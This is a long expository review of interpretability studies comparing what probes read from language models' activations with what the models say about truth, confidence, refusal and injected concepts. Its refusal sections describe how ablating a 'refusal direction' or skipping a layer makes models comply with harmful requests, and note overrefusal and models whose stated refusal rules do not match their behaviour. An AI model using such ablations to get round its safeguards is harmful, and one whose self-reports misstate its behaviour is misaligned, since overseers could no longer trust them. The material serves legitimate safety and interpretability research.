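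Even a genuine truth signal might not affect what the model does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* summarises a 2023 critique by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that such probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes. Adarsh and colleagues partly answer this by showing that pushing activations along their truth directions reliably flipped the models' outputs, so later layers can respond to these directions. Their result doesn't establish whether later layers respond to the signal at its natural strength.

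A shortage of layers probably doesn't explain why models fail to state what probes find. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best truth probes on the natural-language datasets were at layers 13 to 17, which leaves 15 to 19 layers to produce an answer. Qwen2.5-7B had only 8 or 9 left. In the logic test, the verdict was readable by layer 16 of 28 and reached the output scores, where the misplaced cutoff hid it. These figures apply when the model answers straight after the statement. If the question came much later, the model would also have to retrieve the verdict or work it out again.

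The errors that remain once the cutoff is right are the best candidates for knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. Qwen3-4B, whose cutoff was already about right, made 82 errors in the logic test. A probe trained on other logical structures gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of them, or about 52. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it made about 60 errors, roughly 30 of which must have been on questions that the model answered correctly.

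## At what depth does confidence become readable, and can the model put a number on it?

Researchers can check a truth probe's verdict against the model's own, but confidence is a matter of degree. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The output layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 70%. A probe trained on the model's earlier successes and failures estimates an 85% chance that the answer will be right. When the user asks how sure it is, the model writes "95%". People call all three numbers "confidence", but they need not agree.

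The token probability measures how likely the model is to write that word next. It can be low even for a fact the model has learned well, because "The" or "It's" would also start a good answer. The probe's estimate depends on its training labels and may partly reflect how hard the question looks. The model generates the stated number as text, so it may write "95" because people often do. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, which suggests the models were imitating human habits.

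### Calibration with ten answers

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by the confidence attached to them, then compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

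Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. The table shows three ways it could rate them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the six right answers, 80% for the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 90% for five answers (four right), 40% for the other five (two right) | 0.05 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the answers rated 90% are right 80% of the time, an error of 0.1, and those rated 40% are right 40% of the time, an error of 0, so the average error is 0.05. Rating every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to double-check. Rating every right answer 90% and every wrong answer 80% separates them perfectly, but it would badly mislead anyone who took the 80% at face value.

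Real models can also do better on one measure and worse on the other. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to trivia questions. Qwen 2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.65, while Gemma 3 27B was less well calibrated (ECE 0.12) but better at ranking its answers (AUC 0.71).

### Predicting success before the answer

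Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether activations predict if a model will answer a question correctly before it writes anything. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and averaged the activations separately for questions it got right and wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and their probe scores a new question by how far its activation lies along that direction.

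The scores were poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The table gives the best layer (counting from zero) and the AUC on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. For comparison, it also includes the confidence each model stated and a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question, produced by a separate OpenAI model.

| Model | Best layer | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
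|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.515 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.619 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |

The levelling off near the middle is more reliable than any result about which layer is best. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 14 and 16 were practically tied on TriviaQA, while the best layer for naming a city's country was 30.

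In five of the six models, the text-only classifier beat the probe, so on familiar kinds of question you can predict success fairly well without looking inside the model. The probe's advantage appeared when the researchers trained both on trivia and tested them on other tasks. On simple arithmetic, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.858 and the text-only classifier 0.528. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's competence that carries over to new topics. It didn't carry over to GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where every probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Success on such problems may depend on steps the model hasn't written yet.

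The models' stated confidence usually did much worse than the probe, and Llama 3.1 8B's was at chance on four of the six datasets. Apart from GSM8K, where neither did well, the only exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835. The probe scored lower there largely because it read layer 76, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had chosen because it worked best on trivia. Layer 32 would have given 0.979 on arithmetic.

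It is less certain what these probes detect. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", which the training labels counted as a wrong answer. Yet those questions scored lower than the ones where the model tried and failed, so the probes seem to track something like confidence as well as correctness. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that such probes track how concentrated the model's answers would be across many samples. A model that answers "Sydney" 19 times out of 20 would then get a high score despite being wrong.

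*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on activations from after the solution were better calibrated at most depths than probes trained on activations from before it. Averaged over several open models, calibration was best at around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. The probes also outperformed the models' stated confidence in all three domains tested, by 0.09 to 0.15 AUC for factual recall and logic and by less for maths.

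### How much of the gap is calibration?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model trained to forecast events. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for its stated forecasts and 0.044 for a probe on layer 21.

A probe learns its calibration from labelled outcomes, and anyone with the same outcomes could correct the model's stated numbers, for example by reading "93%" as 70%. A lower ECE for the probe therefore isn't evidence that it has found information missing from those numbers. Similarly, a misplaced cutoff explained most of the truth probe's lead in the logic test. A higher AUC is better evidence, because a correction that keeps the stated numbers in the same order can't improve their ranking.

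*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a case in which probes reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It attributes the difference to a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but doesn't reach the output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for multi-step problems. Probes could detect when a model was calculating from a corrupted intermediate value, but its stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final answer looked plausible.

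### Does the model prepare the number or compute it when asked?

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and retrieve the result later. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, tested these possibilities mainly in the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B.

The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". Two tokens mattered most: the line break after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. The line break comes before the request, so nothing the model computes at the line break can depend on the request.

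Kumaran and colleagues first took the difference between the average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence trials, and added this vector to the model's activations. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the rating most at layers 21 to 25 (a relative depth of 0.34 to 0.40). Adding it at the final colon had the largest effect at layers 30 to 35 (0.48 to 0.56). It had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the colon before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word.

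A second experiment replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. The effect peaked at layer 26. Swaps between trials with similar ratings controlled for the disruption caused by inserting any activation from another question. The method resembles an injection experiment but uses a naturally occurring state. Because the question and answer stayed the same, the results show that the report depends causally on that state.

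To trace the route, they blocked attention between chosen tokens over 12 layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |

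Information from the answer seems to collect at the line break. It reaches the final colon about eight layers later, which leaves the model at least 25 layers to turn it into a rating. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38% at around layer 40, so the rating isn't simply a readout of token probabilities.

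The model appears to prepare its confidence just after the answer, before the request, but the blocking results support this less strongly than the swaps do. Blocking the route from the line break changed only about twice as many ratings as the control did, and with the original, longer prompt it changed no more than the control. In the longer prompt, the information may have travelled through the hundred or so tokens of instructions between the line break and the final colon. The model could also have re-examined the answer at those tokens, after the request, and blocking only the final colon doesn't rule this out. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main route, not necessarily the only one.

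It is also unclear whether the model prepares a rating in ordinary conversation, because the prompt begins by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which hints at a review. The basic pattern held for other prompts and datasets, for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, for the reasoning model Magistral Small. The exception was that averaging out the activation at the line break didn't disrupt Magistral's ratings, possibly because its reasoning text held the same information in many places.

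This study comes closest to measuring a decoding profile and a report profile for confidence in the same model. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict whether the answer was correct and what rating the model would give. Both could be decoded at earlier layers from the line break than from the final colon. But the researchers scored correctness by AUC and ratings by the share of variation explained, so there is no common threshold for comparing the layers at which the two became readable.

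The interventions also show why the probes' best layer can be misleading. At around layer 40, activations at the line break added most to the prediction of the rating, but changing them had the most effect at layers 21 to 26. By layer 40, the final colon's position had already received most of the information it used from the line break.

### Confidence in words

Models also express doubt without a number, as in "I'm not sure, but maybe Bournemouth". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction for such hedging in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of questions that the model went on to answer with and without hedging. The two groups separated clearly from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made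 them more assertive.

How much a model will hedge can be partly read from its internal states before the answer begins, while Gemma's confidence rating depended on a state that formed after the answer. These results are compatible because hedging is part of writing the answer, and the rating evaluates that answer once it exists.

Hedging was an unreliable guide to how much the model's answers varied. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this spread and hedging was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, which asks about less familiar subjects. The measure exaggerates the mismatch because answering "I don't know" every time counts as no spread, and the model declined 43% of the PopQA questions. When the researchers adjusted the hedging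 direction to match the spread, confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy inside Qwen-2.5-7B. Linear probes explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence and 55% of that in accuracy, but the two probes' directions were almost at right angles at every layer. Such a model could state a confidence that has little to do with its chance of being right, even though both can be read from its internal states. However, when the directions were computed from differences between averages instead, their cosine similarity was 0.26 with one prompt and −0.63 with another (0 would mean a right angle). The angle therefore depends on the method and on whether the model solves the problem and rates its confidence in the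 same prompt.

### Neurofeedback

People write about confidence, so a model could learn to talk about it from text alone. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked whether a model can learn to report an arbitrary direction in its activations. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it.

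The researchers choose a layer $\ell$ and a direction $w_\ell$. The model reads a sentence $x$, and they average its activations over the sentence's tokens to get $\bar h_\ell(x)$. The label is

$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_\ell \cdot \bar h_\ell(x) \ge \theta_\ell, \qquad y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where the threshold $\theta_\ell$ is the median, so that half the sentences get each label. For example, "I returned the wallet" might score 2.1 and "I read her diary" −1.4. With a median of 0.3, they get labels 1 and 0. The prompt shows up to 256 sentences with their labels, describes the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain", and asks for the label of a new sentence. It never explains what the direction means.

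The sentences described moral and immoral acts. One direction at each layer came from a probe trained to separate the two kinds. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose with the number of examples. It rose fastest and highest for the moral direction, and it was higher for components that accounted for more variation. Accuracy also varied by layer in a way that neither factor explained. A linear classifier with full access to the activations was much more accurate than the model on every direction.

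In a separate task, the model had to shift its activations towards a given label. Li and colleagues measured the effect as the gap between the average scores under the two instructions, divided by the spread of the scores. The effect was generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models when the model wrote its own sentence, but much smaller, and close to zero in early layers, when the researchers supplied the sentence. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 components moved that component more than they moved the others on average, but prompts aimed at component 128 or 512 did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of the 4,096 in its residual stream. This is a rough estimate because they tested no components between 32 and 128.

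Accurate reporting does not by itself show that the model has access to the activation. For the moral direction, the model could do well by noticing that sentences about kind acts tend to get a 1 and then judging the new sentence, as any reader of the transcript could. The major components may also follow visible features, such as topic or sentence length. Failure on a minor component does not show that the model lacks access either, because 256 examples are too few to pin down an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions. Li and colleagues say they do not claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

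A useful control would be to give the same sentences and labels to a different model. If it predicted the labels equally well, the first model's accuracy would not be evidence of special access to its own activations. A stronger test, as with the sentence about Sydney, would change the activation but not the text, then check whether the reported label changes. Labels defined at the last layer offer a simpler check. Later tokens have no access to that layer's output, so accurate reports must have another source.

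## At what depth is a refusal settled, and can the model foresee it?

A chat model may refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room because of the word "kill". It may have misjudged the request as harmful, or judged it correctly and refused anyway. Recognising harm, deciding to refuse and writing the first words of the refusal can happen at different layers and tokens, so the depth of a refusal depends on which of these a researcher measures.

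### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) takes the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, at each layer and at each token that the chat template adds after the request, then keeps the most effective vector. Removing this "refusal direction" makes models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. But chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in activations reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

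Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the exceptions to separate them: harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At each layer they scored an activation $h$ by its cosine similarity to two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the last token of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped with requests of the same harmfulness, at all layers of the three models tested. At the last template token, just before the reply, they grouped with requests that got the same response from the model. This grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, but only in later layers in Llama 2 7B. Removing the template tokens also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

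Many of the accepted harmful requests came from a separate dataset, because the models refused nearly everything in the other two. Those requests may have been milder, which would also bring them closer to the harmless group. The refused harmless requests don't have this problem and showed the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues then asked the model whether each request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests in Qwen2, the answer began to change to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so that direction seems to represent refusal but not the judgment of harm. Both directions could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. The harmfulness direction did so most often when added at layer 9 (94% refused), and the refusal direction when added at layer 11 (100%).

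### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families before and after chat training. They measured what each block adds to the residual stream. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests better using attention updates than MLP updates, especially in early layers. To track refusal, they applied the logit lens before and after each update and computed

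$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z$ is a token's score, $R$ is a set of refusal words and $C$ a set of compliance words. If an MLP block raises this score by 3 for harmful requests and by 1 for harmless ones, its selective contribution is 2. In the chat models, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLP blocks' positive contributions, compared with 23% before chat training. Harmfulness was already decodable before that training, which did not make it systematically easier to decode. Chat training therefore seems mainly to teach models to turn an existing distinction into a refusal.

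Refusal words that appear late don't prove that the decision was made late, because the logit lens reads early layers poorly. The shift towards late layers is also less certain than the overall increase in refusal writing. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs of models identical input, refusal writing was stronger after training in all six, but its distribution across layers varied.

Other models show a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9 of a multilingual model, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing up to the output at layer 18. The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles throughout. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 raised the scores of refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions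 diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Refusal may also use only part of what the model has computed about a request. In tests on an OLMo model, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, not on the broader set of directions that affected moral judgments.

Later layers can still change whether a model refuses, even after a probe can detect that the request is harmful. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a probe at layer 16 that separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946. Skipping a single later layer while the model read the prompt turned a refusal into compliance, and restoring one turned compliance into a refusal, although the probe strongly marked the prompt as harmful in both cases. These examples don't establish how often such reversals happen.

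In reasoning models, the token position matters as well as the layer. Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed decodable while six Qwen models reasoned, but the MLP blocks added little refusal signal until the answer began. The models may have decided to refuse earlier, because the measure tracks words that could open a refusal, and these are unlikely to come next in the middle of a reasoning text.

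### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse questions that they lack the information to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared this kind of refusal with other states in the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. The 784 questions covered science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, some about obscure ones, and the rest about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147, all of which were post-cutoff questions.

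Kazei trained linear probes at every layer on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The ranges below cover the layers where probe accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best.

| What the probe predicts | Best layer (range) | Accuracy | Lead over majority baseline | Lead over best prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question is post-cutoff | 13 (10–20) | 98.2% | 36.0 points | 3.0 |
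| Answer will be correct | 18 (10–28) | 82.4% | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Same, pre-cutoff questions only | 18 (9–28) | 84.8% | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Same, obscure questions only | 7 (1–28) | 80.5% | 13.8 | −2.5 |
| Refusal rather than wrong answer | 28 (16–28) | 89.4% | 16.2 | 7.4 |
| Same, post-cutoff questions only | 28 (20–28) | 87.0% | 24.4 | 9.6 |

The majority baseline always predicts the more common label. The prompt baselines are classifiers that use features of the question instead of the activations. These features include the question's words, its length and any year it mentions. The version with the most features also uses the question's subject and an annotator's difficulty category.

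Whether a question falls after the cutoff is readable from the early layers onward, which makes sense because nearly every post-cutoff question names a year. Correctness is most readable in the middle of the network, while the distinction between refusals and wrong answers keeps getting clearer up to the last layer. The ranges for these peaks overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, and on obscure questions the best layer is almost meaningless.

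The refusal probe at layer 28 reads an activation that a single matrix multiplication turns into the model's word scores. When Kazei multiplied the probe's direction by the output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The refusals nearly always began with something like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe had largely learned to detect the next word.

### How a baseline can remove an apparent signal

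On pre-cutoff questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 77% right in history but only 27% in cinema. A rule that predicted success for every history and culture question and failure for every science and cinema question would be right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the majority baseline. A probe could gain the same 18 points just by recognising the subject, even if the activations held no information about whether the model knew a particular answer. The best prompt baseline reached 81.8%, which leaves 3 points of the probe's 32-point lead, a difference within the variation between test splits.

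The model might still estimate its chances internally, perhaps from the subject and the year, as the baseline does. The comparison shows only that the probe's accuracy isn't good evidence of anything beyond those features.

A similar control weakens the neurofeedback result of Li and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict labels derived from its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained classifiers on the word embeddings that enter the first layer, and these classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions for the main principal component. When random relabelling broke the link between the labels and sentence meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to the majority baseline.

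Kazei's refusal probe beats the prompt baseline by about four times the spread between test splits. But whether its lead is larger than the correctness probe's depends on who grades the answers. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and the refusal probe beat a baseline built on the question's words by 7.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the correctness probe. With labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, the refusal probe's lead fell to 3.9 points and the correctness probe's rose to 9.8.

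The results also differ between models. In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal probe peaked at layer 19 and beat the best prompt baseline by 16.3 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, it led by only 2.2 points on these questions but by 18 to 25 points on two other sets. Llama's correctness signal was also much stronger than Qwen3-1.7B's, with a lead of 24.9 points on PopQA compared with 4.4.

Kazei then added the refusal probe's direction at the last prompt token, on 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. When the added vector was almost as long as the activation, 97% of the new answers began with words typical of refusals, but only 30% were refusals. One of the others began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for *Emilia Pérez*. Forcing the word "As" without changing any activations gave a similar refusal rate, 37%. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left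 most correct answers intact. In this model, the last layer settles how the reply opens, and the words that follow determine whether it becomes a refusal.

### Can a model predict its refusals?

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request and how confident they were, then gave each model the same request in a fresh conversation. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, most of them in three wordings.

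| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when it usually complies | Accuracy when it usually refuses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 0.216 |

The two middle columns cover requests near the boundary, which the model refused 20 to 40% or 60 to 80% of the time, meaning one or two of the three wordings. Always predicting the more common response to such a request would be right 67% of the time, and GPT-5.2's predictions there were hardly more accurate. The models' confidence ratings often didn't reflect their uncertainty, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Sonnet 4.5's ratings were more useful. It gave the highest rating to its predictions for 85% of requests, and 98.3% of those predictions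 were correct.

To separate discrimination from bias, Gondil used a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Llama's $d'$ was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but Llama predicted refusal far too often, and only 68.7% of its predictions were right on requests that it consistently answered. Like Qwen3-0.6B, which tended to answer YES in the logic test, Llama discriminated fairly well but had a misplaced cutoff.

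High overall accuracy partly reflects how many of the requests were easy to classify. Two-thirds came from the three mildest of five harm levels, and the models refused 0.3% of requests at the third level and 57% at the fourth. If they answered nearly everything at the first two levels and refused nearly everything at the fifth, a rule that predicts refusal only for the top two levels would be about 93% accurate without asking any model. Gondil did not test an outside predictor.

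Models do worse when they have to state their refusal rules in general terms. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of harm and checked whether their behaviour matched. Consistency was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B. The o4-mini score leaves out the 29% of categories in which it gave no testable rule. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B claimed to refuse without exception in more than 70% of categories, but they often complied when a harmful request was reworded.

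### Is a prediction a report?

A prediction from a separate run can't be a report of the later decision, because the state behind that decision doesn't exist yet. But the model reads the request during the prediction run and may form much the same harmfulness state as it will later. The prediction would then be accurate because the same network processed the same text twice. Singh and colleagues make the related point that a model could succeed at self-prediction by simulating its own forward pass, without representing any of its states as its own.

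Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models given the same information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites an objection from Song and colleagues, who found that models are better in general at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in modelling themselves and attributes it to access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't consider it evidence of introspection. Gondil's study had no outside predictor, so its results can't show even that advantage for refusals.

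The question about harm that Zhao and colleagues asked comes closer to testing a report, because changing the internal state changed the answer while the text stayed the same. But their question was about the request rather than the model's own decision. An experimenter could instead ask "Will you refuse?" in the same conversation, alter the refusal state at the template tokens, and check whether the answer changes to match. The refusal direction favours "No", so a model pushed towards refusing might deny that it was going to refuse. Using arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" for the answers would reduce this problem.

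The altered state would also have to be accessible to later tokens, which rules out the last-layer state that Kazei's best refusal probe used in Qwen3-1.7B. The grouping by refusal in the early layers of Llama 3 is a better candidate, because most of the network comes after it and is available to produce an answer.

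## At which injection depths does a model report an injected concept?

In concept injection, experimenters change a state inside the model and then ask the model about it, which the refusal studies rarely did. Claude Opus 4.1 reports the concept most often when it is injected about two thirds of the way up the layers, and Gemma 3 27B when it is injected 60% of the way up. In two larger open models, however, detection peaks for injections in the lowest third. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how the experimenters set the injection strength and what they counted as a success.

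### Lindsey's procedure

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey sends the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at the last token before the reply. That activation reflects bread, but also the form of the request and the fact that a reply is about to begin. To remove what all such requests have in common, he subtracts the average activation for 100 other words, such as "desks", "gondolas" and "laughter":

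$$v_\ell(\text{bread}) = h_\ell(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_\ell(w)$$

The injection happens in a new conversation. The user's first message tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the user asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" From the line break before this question until the end of the reply, the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at every token, always at the same layer:

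$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the activation for "bread" is (3, 5), and the average for the other words is (1, 4). The vector is then (2, 1), and adding it at strength 2 changes an activation of (0, 6) to (4, 8).

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A reply succeeds only if it is coherent, claims a detection and names the injected word or something close to it. The claim must come before the word or together with it, because the injection continues while the model writes. A model that has already written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong, and that inference would fail Lindsey's criterion of internality. In one reply, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported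 an injected thought.

On control trials, the model gets the same prompt without an injection. None of the production models (the versions Anthropic released) claimed a detection in 100 control trials, a result that is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect thoughts when nothing had been injected.

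### The peak in Claude

Lindsey injected concepts at layers spaced roughly evenly through each model, with 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two thirds of the way up, where it succeeded on about 20% of trials at strength 2 and did about equally well at strength 4. Opus 4 reached a similar rate, and the other Claude models did worse. Their success rates also usually peaked in the upper half of the layers, though some peaks were broader.

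The 20% rate comes from ten successes in 50 trials, which is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 33%. Choosing the best of many combinations also tends to exaggerate the rate. A variant of the prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials, so the success rate is probably not due to chance. The position of the peak is less certain, because a neighbouring layer with a true rate of 15% could outscore the best layer by chance.

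If an injection is too weak, the model usually denies detecting anything, and if it is too strong, the concept takes over the reply. With "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At layers above the peak, the injection sometimes makes the model mention the concept without recognising an injected thought, or before recognising one. The late injection clearly affects the output in these cases, so a weak vector doesn't explain the model's failure to report it.

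### The same vectors with a different question

In the second experiment, Lindsey injected the vector only over an unrelated sentence and asked the model either to name the injected word or to copy the sentence. A grader matched the named word to a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The copied sentence had to be exact. The best injection layer was the same as before, about two thirds of the way through the model.

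The injection stopped before the model answered, so the answering token had to retrieve the concept in the top third of the network. In the maths problems that Csordás and colleagues studied, later tokens used very little information from those layers, but Opus 4.1 can evidently retrieve an injected concept from them, at least when prompted to.

A third experiment used prefilling, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply. Lindsey again asked the model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in an arbitrary answer such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" over the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. Lindsey used a vector for some other word as a control. Injecting the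 "bread" vector after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect.

This effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. The injection was ineffective at the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments.

The second and third experiments used the same concept vectors, sentences and range of strengths, so the quality of the vectors at each layer can't explain why the peak moved. The difference must come from how the model uses the injected state, which depends on the question. Lindsey concludes that several mechanisms are involved, and suggests that in the prefill experiment certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with a stored intention. If those heads were at 60% of the model's depth, for example, an injection at 67% would come too late to affect them, but heads in later layers could still retrieve the word for a direct answer.

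### Separating detection from naming in Gemma

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials where the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured detection and naming separately in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, using Lindsey's 50 words and 450 more. Their detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model reported noticing something. To measure naming alone, they started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish the sentence. They call the success rate forced identification.

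Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers. Forced identification kept rising towards the late layers. The combined rate was highest at layer 37, a relative depth of 0.60, with strength 4. That layer is a compromise, as an invented example shows. Suppose that whether the model notices an injection has no bearing on whether it can name the concept, so that the combined rate is the product of the other two:

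| Injection layer | Detected | Named after a prefilled "yes" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 37 | 40% | 55% | 22% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The combined rate peaked at layer 37, even though detection was better at layer 25 and naming was better at layer 50. A peak in the combined rate, like the one in Opus 4.1, therefore doesn't show which depth is best for either ability. In Gemma, detection and naming were not independent at every depth. Concepts that the model detected more often were also easier for it to name, but only when they were injected in the middle-to-late layers.

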